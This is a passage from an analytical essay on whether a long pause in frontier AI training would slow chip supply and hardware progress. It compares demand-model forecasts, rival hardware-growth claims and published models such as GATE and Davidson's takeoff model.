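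Supporters and critics should both have expected almost no visible change. If a supporter had given that outcome a 95 per cent chance and a critic 99 per cent, observing it would shift the odds in the critic's favour by a factor of only 1.04. A much stronger test would need several labs to stop for a year or more, with no known end date and too little customer demand to keep their chips in use.

### What each side should expect from a long pause

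Suppose a pause stops all training and research at the five labs, and the industry expects it to last at least five years. If the labs have the same split between research and service as OpenAI had in 2025, the pause would put about 22 per cent of new AI chip purchases at risk. The table compares later results with forecasts that researchers saved just before the pause. Its thresholds are judgements based on the exposure estimates for each part of the supply chain.

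| Outcome | Delay | Demand model expects | Rival expects | Against the demand model | Against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for new HBM and packaging lines | 3–12 months | At least 20% below forecast | Within 5% of forecast | Plans hold although labs have cancelled orders | Makers drop plans although tools are available |
| TSMC's capex plan for the following year | 6–15 months | At least 10% below forecast | Within 5% of forecast | TSMC keeps the plan without new subsidies | TSMC cuts it while phone and PC sales hold up |
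| Orders for ASML's machines | 6–18 months | Customers delay or cancel | Other buyers take the free places | The order book stays as long | Free places go unsold |
| AI chips shipped | 1–3 years | On forecast until the queue is gone, then at least 10% below | Close to forecast throughout | On forecast after the queue is gone, at steady prices | Idle lines even after price cuts |
| Accelerator and HBM technology | 1–4 years | Smaller budgets, longer gaps, slower gains | Same pace | Same pace on much smaller budgets | Slower gains after budget cuts |
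| Process nodes | 5–7 years | Some delay unless phone makers pay more | On schedule | On schedule with far less research money | Delays that follow research cuts |

Some critics expect other buyers to replace the labs during a pause. If they are right, those buyers' orders should rise visibly within the first year or two, and research budgets should hold up. Other critics expect the long-run trend to continue regardless of sales, in which case chips should keep improving even while orders and budgets shrink. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers should record who buys chips as well as how many are sold.

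### Forecasts to register now

A supporter and a critic could write down probabilities today for outcomes that companies will publish anyway.

They could start with TSMC's capital spending plan for 2027, which it will probably announce in January. The forecast is that the midpoint will be at least $70 billion. Analysts expected $75–90 billion in October, after both pauses, so each side might reasonably give the forecast about an 85 per cent chance of being right. It tests whether the pauses had a delayed effect that did not show in the October reports. A midpoint below $64 billion, the top of the 2026 range, would deserve investigation, but the pauses might not be the cause, because TSMC has said it is planning cautiously for 2027 as expensive components hurt consumer markets.

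A forecast about Nvidia would test whether research budgets follow sales. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported 103 per cent more revenue than a year earlier and 57 per cent more operating expenses, which include research. That is an elasticity of about 0.6, the same as for its research spending from 2021 to 2024. If revenue grows by at least 60 per cent in the financial year ending in January 2028, R&D spending should rise by at least 30 per cent. The annual report will show the result in early 2028. An R&D increase below 15 per cent would suggest that something other than sales, perhaps the supply of engineers, sets the budget. An increase above 30 per cent would support the link from sales to research spending, but it would not show that Nvidia did more research, because much of the money could go to higher pay.

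The most useful forecast depends on a pause that may never happen. If all five labs stop their largest training runs and the research that supports them for at least 12 months, starting before the end of 2028, SK Hynix's capex in the next calendar year will be at least 20 per cent below the average analyst forecast from the month before the halt. SK Hynix suits this test because demand for HBM depends heavily on AI, and its annual accounts would show the result by April 2030 at the latest. The forecast should be void if worldwide phone or PC shipments fall by more than 10 per cent in the same year, since that alone could make a memory company cut its spending.

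A supporter of the demand model might give this cut a 70 per cent chance, and a critic 20 per cent. If SK Hynix then cut its spending, the odds would shift by a factor of 3.5 towards the supporter's view, and if it didn't, they would shift by a factor of about 2.7 towards the critic's.

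## What a scenario of hardware growth during a pause would have to show

In a forecast about a pause, RobertM's critic predicted 64 times as much computing per dollar after three years. The forecast multiplies a few factors together, and we can already compare most of them with events, without waiting for a pause.

### The 64-fold forecast

The critic wrote in 2024, when the RTX 4090 was Nvidia's fastest gaming card. He estimated that it was four times better at inference than the 3090, and he imagined Nvidia releasing the 5090, 6090 and 7090 during a three-year pause. Three fourfold gains multiply to 64. He added that algorithms, the methods that determine how much computing a model needs, had improved faster than hardware. Counting them as a second factor of 64 gives 4,096. Spending on the largest training runs had been tripling every year, but he assumed it would only double each year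 during the pause. That multiplies the total by 8, to about 32,000.

Nvidia's specifications and launch prices show what happened to the cards.

| Card | Release | Launch price | 32-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | $1,499 | 36 | 936 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | $1,599 | 83 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | 105 | 1,792 |

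In 32-bit arithmetic the 4090 is 2.3 times as fast as the 3090. The critic's fourfold gain is about right only if the comparison includes the 4090's 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 3090 lacked. The 5090 is 27 per cent faster than the 4090 in 32-bit arithmetic but cost 25 per cent more, so speed per dollar hardly changed. Its faster memory helps more with language models and amounts to a 1.4-fold gain per dollar. The comparison most favourable to the 5090 includes its new 4-bit format and gives a twofold gain per dollar.

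The 6090 and 7090 have not appeared, and according to rumours that Sims reported, the next generation will arrive in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. A three-year pause that began in 2024 would probably have included one new generation instead of three. The last two generations took 25 and 27 months to arrive. At that pace, even if each generation brought a fourfold gain, performance would increase about sevenfold in three years.

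The AI boom may have held these gaming cards back by drawing memory and engineers away from gaming. A pause can't have been the cause, because the labs kept buying chips throughout. Data-centre chips are a better guide to AI computing, and their price-performance rose by a factor of 1.42 a year in Vladimir_Nesov's comparison.

If computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, a dollar buys 2.2 to 2.7 times as much computing after three years. A 64-fold gain would take 12 to 16 years at that rate. The critic also expected Nvidia's near-monopoly to end, and competition could add a one-time gain of up to 2.5-fold by removing Nvidia's profit margin. That would bring the three-year gain to at most about 7-fold, a ninth of his 64-fold figure.

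His other two factors need separate estimates. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites studies in which the computing needed for a given result halves every 8 to 16 months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

| Factor over three years | Critic | Recalculated |
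|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 64 | 2.2–2.7 |
| Better algorithms | 64 | 5–43 |
| Larger budgets | 8 | 1–8 |
| All three multiplied | about 32,000 | about 10–940 |

The corrected total is still large. With flat budgets it is a factor of about 10 to 120. For comparison, GPT-4 used roughly 65 times as much raw computing as GPT-3. Much of the worry about a jump after a pause therefore remains even without the 64-fold hardware claim. But most of the corrected total comes from algorithms, so it is weak evidence about whether chips would keep improving.

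The factors also depend on each other. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so a pause that stopped large experiments would slow algorithmic progress. One commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding computing and staff. If that guess is right, much of the algorithmic gain would still happen during a three-year pause.

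The eightfold budget increase depends on chip production. Combined with 2.7 times the computing per dollar, it would make a training run about 22 times larger. If OpenAI's final training runs took less than a quarter of its own computing, they used less than 3 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A run 22 times as large could need up to 60 per cent of that total. A lab could buy that much only if someone had kept building chip factories during the pause, or if the lab took chips from almost everyone else.

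### When continued growth fits the demand model

RobertM asked his critics to explain how hardware could keep improving during a pause, as their scenario assumes, if chip companies depend on expected sales. Several explanations would work, but each needs its own evidence, and most could account for continued growth only for a limited time.

Other buyers could take the labs' place. The critic came closest to this explanation when he mentioned gamers and the demand for inference. To support it, he would need signed orders at pre-pause prices from companies that neither serve the labs nor build on their models. The orders would have to include HBM and advanced packaging, and cover the labs' planned growth as well as their current purchases. Good revenue from each installed chip would also help show that the new buyers could afford to keep ordering.

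A backlog of orders from other buyers can also make up for the labs' lost purchases, but only temporarily, because the backlog is fixed and the loss recurs every year. Suppose a pause removes 22 per cent of yearly purchases, and other buyers have unfilled orders worth 30 per cent of a year's purchases. Replacing the lost purchases would use up that backlog in about 16 months. The backlog would have to be worth 66 per cent of a year's purchases to cover a three-year pause. Chip companies could show whether it is large enough by publishing order books that separate the labs' orders from everyone else's and count only orders with deposits, because customers in a shortage often order more than they need.

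Investment already committed would keep factories opening for a year or two. By late October 2026, Nvidia had committed $390 billion to its suppliers, about 70 per cent of it due by January 2028. If a pause began in late October 2026, those contracts would support suppliers for roughly the first 15 months, and much less after that. To check whether committed investment would continue, we could look at the cancellation terms and how many of the tools have already reached the factory, but neither would show whether anyone planned to build the next one.

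If the industry expects the pause to end soon, it may keep building for the surge in demand afterwards. A critic could show that the industry expects this with data-centre leases that start after the end date, or with tool orders timed for delivery just before it. Rental prices for future years would also help. If customers would pay nearly as much to reserve chips for the year after the pause as they did before it was announced, they must expect the labs to return.

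Government money could replace the labs' money, but buying the same chips would be expensive. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. At that pace, 22 per cent of its sales comes to about $100 billion a year. By comparison, the American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, spread over several years. A government could protect chip technology, though not chip output, for far less by paying only for research. Nvidia and TSMC together spent about $19 billion on research in 2024. The evidence would be legislative appropriations and contracts signed by companies. A critic would also have to explain why a government that had just restricted AI training wanted to pay for better AI chips, though military needs or rivalry with China might be reason enough.

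### What forecasting models assume about hardware

Many published forecasts of AI progress take the supply of computing as given. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, uses a path for computing that the user chooses in advance. Epoch AI projected the number of large AI models under several investment scenarios but used the same estimates of hardware price-performance in all of them. If less investment slows chip progress, its low-investment scenarios include too much computing.

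AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research. It leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production. In a forum discussion, one of its developers ran the model with growth in computing for training and experiments stopping at the start of 2027. This moved the date at which AI fully automates a company's coding from 2030 to 2039. When growth stopped at the start of 2029 instead, the delay was only about a year. The model can estimate the effects of a halt in computing growth, but it doesn't estimate whether a pause would cause one.

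Whitfill and colleagues studied a slowdown more directly, using METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on the computing available for experiments, and derive from this that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computing, so halving one halves the other. They then apply OpenAI's own spending projection, in which growth slows from about 2028, and find that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

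Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so these delays come from slower spending alone. Suppose spending grows 1.1-fold a year and computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold. If the slower spending also cut growth in computing per dollar to 1.2-fold, total computing and time horizons would both grow about a third more slowly. A supporter of the demand model should therefore expect longer delays than the published ones.

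GATE does let hardware respond to spending, in two ways. The first is a law for chip efficiency:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

H is the computing power a dollar buys, and I is yearly spending on hardware research. θ sets the general productivity of research. φ (0.0769 by default) makes further gains harder as chips improve, and λ (0.14 by default) determines how much extra research money helps. The model starts with research spending of $100 billion a year and efficiency growing by 27.5 per cent a year. To keep up that growth, the research budget has to rise by about 16 per cent a year.

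The next table applies this law to a research budget that stays flat or falls by half on the first day. It leaves out the physical ceiling on efficiency that GATE also includes.

| Research budget | Gain in computing per dollar, 3 years | Gain, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.2-fold | 12-fold |
| Halved, λ = 0.14 | 2.1-fold | 10-fold |
| Halved, λ = 1 | 1.5-fold | 3.7-fold |

With GATE's default value, losing half the research money has little effect for three years, which is close to what critics of the demand model expect. But the default has a weak basis, because Epoch AI did not use any chip company's budget to estimate it. Epoch AI took a value of 0.4 for research labour from data on Stockfish, a chess program, and multiplied it by 0.35 to convert labour into money. Users can choose values from 0.0625 to 1, and a value of 1 corresponds to Bloom and colleagues' assumption that progress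 is proportional to research effort. The two sides could therefore both use GATE and reach opposite conclusions by choosing different values.

The second response concerns how fast anyone can add computing. GATE makes the cost rise steeply with speed:

cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1)

Q is the existing stock of computing, and x is the amount added in a year as a fraction of that stock. The exponent χ is 4, with a range of 3 to 5. The timescale a is two years, with a range of one to four, and is based partly on a study of 635 chip factories that took 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. With these defaults, doubling the stock in a year costs 10 times the normal price per unit, and tripling it costs 39 times.

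The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, and chip prices did not rise anything like 39-fold. One likely reason is that AI used only about an eighth of advanced logic wafers that year and could draw on capacity built for phones. The steep cost curve may fit actual prices better once AI becomes the main user of advanced logic wafers.

If the curve is right, a loss of demand mostly makes chips cheaper. When buyers are doubling the stock every year, halving their spending reduces the computing they add by only 23 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.4. If the curve is too steep, output would fall further. GATE also models the choices of a single planner who foresees the whole future, whereas a chip company would have to guess how long a pause would last. Epoch AI offers an optional component for investor uncertainty, which can limit large upfront investments.

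In GATE, 30 per cent of the chip stock is retired each year, an assumption based on how long the graphics chips in an American supercomputer lasted. Even at that rate, if output froze at about 11 million H100-equivalents a year, the stock would grow from 16 million to about 28 million in three years. A pause could therefore stop all growth in chip output and still create an overhang, leaving the labs with far more computing power when they restart.

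Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, described in his *Takeoff speeds report*, links hardware and AI progress through two feedback loops. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, explain both. In the first, better AI has more economic impact, which attracts investment that pays for still better AI. In the second, better AI automates more tasks, including chip research, which makes computing cheaper. A pause that froze AI capabilities would interrupt both loops, so in this framework hardware development would lose both funding and automated labour.

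Davidson estimated from graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022 that each doubling of research input produced about 5.2 doublings of efficiency (range 4.3 to 7.1). If that estimate is too high, extra investment speeds up hardware less than his model predicts, and AI takes off more slowly. He also noted that heavy demand could raise chip prices in the short run, depending on how quickly production could expand, but he had not analysed the size of this effect.

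### Two routes to the same growth rate after 2028

The discussion of Vladimir_Nesov's post considered a period when spending on AI stops rising quickly for commercial reasons. A long pause would impose something similar by law. Nesov calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems will grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. If funding then stopped growing, improvements in price-performance alone would take another 22 years to produce the same growth.

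Two routes led to the discussion's projection of about 1.55-fold growth a year from 2028 to 2045:

- Investment grows 1.1-fold a year and computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold, which gives 1.54.
- The area of AI chips produced grows 1.3-fold a year and computing per unit of area grows 1.2-fold, which gives 1.56.

The investment figure comes from a comparison with the dot-com boom. The largest projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. About 25 years later, the largest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. Vladimir_Nesov applied a similar threefold increase to a $140 billion project of the late 2020s and assumed that two years of spending could go into one training system. This gives $840 billion by 2050, six times the cost of the earlier project, or growth of about 9% a year. Several companies have since planned to spend much more than $80 billion a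 year, so the comparison may understate growth.

The routes reach similar results, but their assumptions are hard to reconcile. If chip area grows 1.3-fold a year while investment grows 1.1-fold, each dollar must buy about 18 per cent more chip area every year, and roughly 17 times as much by 2045. According to another comment in the discussion, wafers are becoming more complicated and will probably not get cheaper per unit of area, and TSMC reports that equipment costs rise with each node. Lower profit margins could account for a small part of this increase in area per dollar. The participant who proposed the second route later offered more consistent figures, with chip area per dollar growing 1.1-fold a year and computing per unit of area growing 1.25-fold.

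Both routes also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate however much the industry spends. If slower investment reduced the growth of computing per dollar from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold a year, the first route would give 1.32-fold a year. The second route's estimate would also fall, because chip area could hardly keep growing 1.3-fold while companies built fewer factories. If chip area grew 1.2-fold and efficiency 1.1-fold, the second route would also give 1.32-fold. The agreement between the routes is therefore not evidence against the demand model, because both estimates would be too high if their shared assumption were wrong.

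How far they fall depends on research budgets. A research budget that grew 10 per cent a year in step with investment could more than offset the 6.8 per cent yearly decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, provided the extra money didn't go to higher pay for engineers. Steady investment growth of 10 per cent a year might therefore sustain the old rate of progress. However, Vladimir_Nesov expects a painful crash in the early 2030s, followed by a faster recovery from a lower base. If companies cut research in the crash, both routes would overestimate computing for years afterwards.

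### Three pauses worked through

We can use the evidence about demand to put numbers into s × c × (1 − r) × e, the formula for how far a pause lowers an outcome. Here the outcome is the output of AI chips in the last year of the pause, compared with what it would have been without the pause.

The labs' share of purchases, s, was about 0.44 in 2025 and will probably rise. The ten-year case takes its upper limit, 0.8, from Epoch AI's simple illustration.

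The cut in the labs' demand, c, is larger at first than the share of computing that a cap stops. Suppose a lab has 100 chips, plans to have 300 in a year, and uses a quarter of them for final training runs. Under a cap on those runs it needs only 225. It therefore buys 125 chips instead of 200, a fall of 37.5 per cent. In general, if a cap stops a fraction f of a lab's computing and the lab had planned to grow g-fold that year, then

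c in the first year = f × g ÷ (g − 1)

In later years c falls back to f. It could be much smaller if the lab moves its chips to other research.

The values for r and e are judgements. For r, customers were waiting for chips in 2026, so they would probably buy most of the chips freed by a small cut for a year, but nobody knows how many they would buy after a larger or longer cut. For e, a foundry starts an accelerator's processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships, so it can still adjust roughly two-thirds of a year's output in response to news at the start of that year. Factory plans can also change over three years, and almost everything can change over ten.

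Each cell gives a central value, then a range. For large cuts the calculation uses the formula's exact version.

| Input | One-year training cap | Three-year training cap | Ten-year halt, including inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, labs' share | 0.44 (0.40–0.50) | 0.50 (0.40–0.60) | 0.60 (0.40–0.80) |
| c, part cut | 0.20 (0.05–0.38) | 0.25 (0.10–0.50) | 1.0 (0.9–1.0) |
| r, part replaced | 0.80 (0.50–1.0) | 0.40 (0–0.80) | 0.30 (0–0.70) |
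| e, elasticity | 0.4 (0.2–0.7) | 0.7 (0.3–1.0) | 0.9 (0.7–1.0) |
| Fall in yearly output | 0.7% (0–7%) | 5% (0.2–30%) | 39% (8–80%) |

The ends of each output range are unlikely, because they require every input to be at its extreme at once. Changing one input at a time shows which matters most. In the one-year case it is r, which moves the result between zero and 1.8 per cent. In the three-year case, c moves the result between 2 and 11 per cent, and r moves it between 2 and 9. The labs' share, which has the best data, moves it only between 4 and 6. A better count of the labs' chips would therefore do little to settle the argument about a training cap. Knowing exactly what the cap forbids and who is waiting for chips would help more.

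In the ten-year case, r again has the largest effect, moving the result between 16 and 56 per cent. Its value depends on what the law prohibits. If the halt covered only the five labs, their customers could move to companies running open-weight models, and those companies would need chips of their own. A halt that stopped everyone from running such models would leave much less demand to replace that of the labs.

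These percentages are small compared with the industry's growth. If sales of AI computing power kept growing about 2.5-fold a year for three years, yearly output would grow almost 16-fold without a pause. If other buyers' demand kept growing as planned, output would still grow about 15-fold under the central estimate of the effect of a three-year cap, and 11-fold under the highest estimate. Growth would probably be slower over ten years, but at 1.55-fold a year, a 39 per cent reduction would delay output by little more than a year.

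That figure leaves out the compounding effect of slower improvement in the chips themselves. In the central ten-year case, demand for AI chips falls by 42 per cent. Research spending falls by about 32 per cent if it changes by 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent change in sales, roughly as it did at Nvidia and TSMC during the boom. If computing per dollar kept growing at the old rate of 1.4-fold a year, it would grow 29-fold in ten years. With the cut in research spending and GATE's default λ, it grows about 24-fold. If progress is proportional to research spending, it grows only about 10-fold, and slower technological progress then reduces computing more than the loss of output does. The 10-fold figure is probably too low for the industry as a whole, because phone makers would keep paying for much of the research on process nodes. It is more plausible for the parts of an accelerator that only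 AI customers buy.
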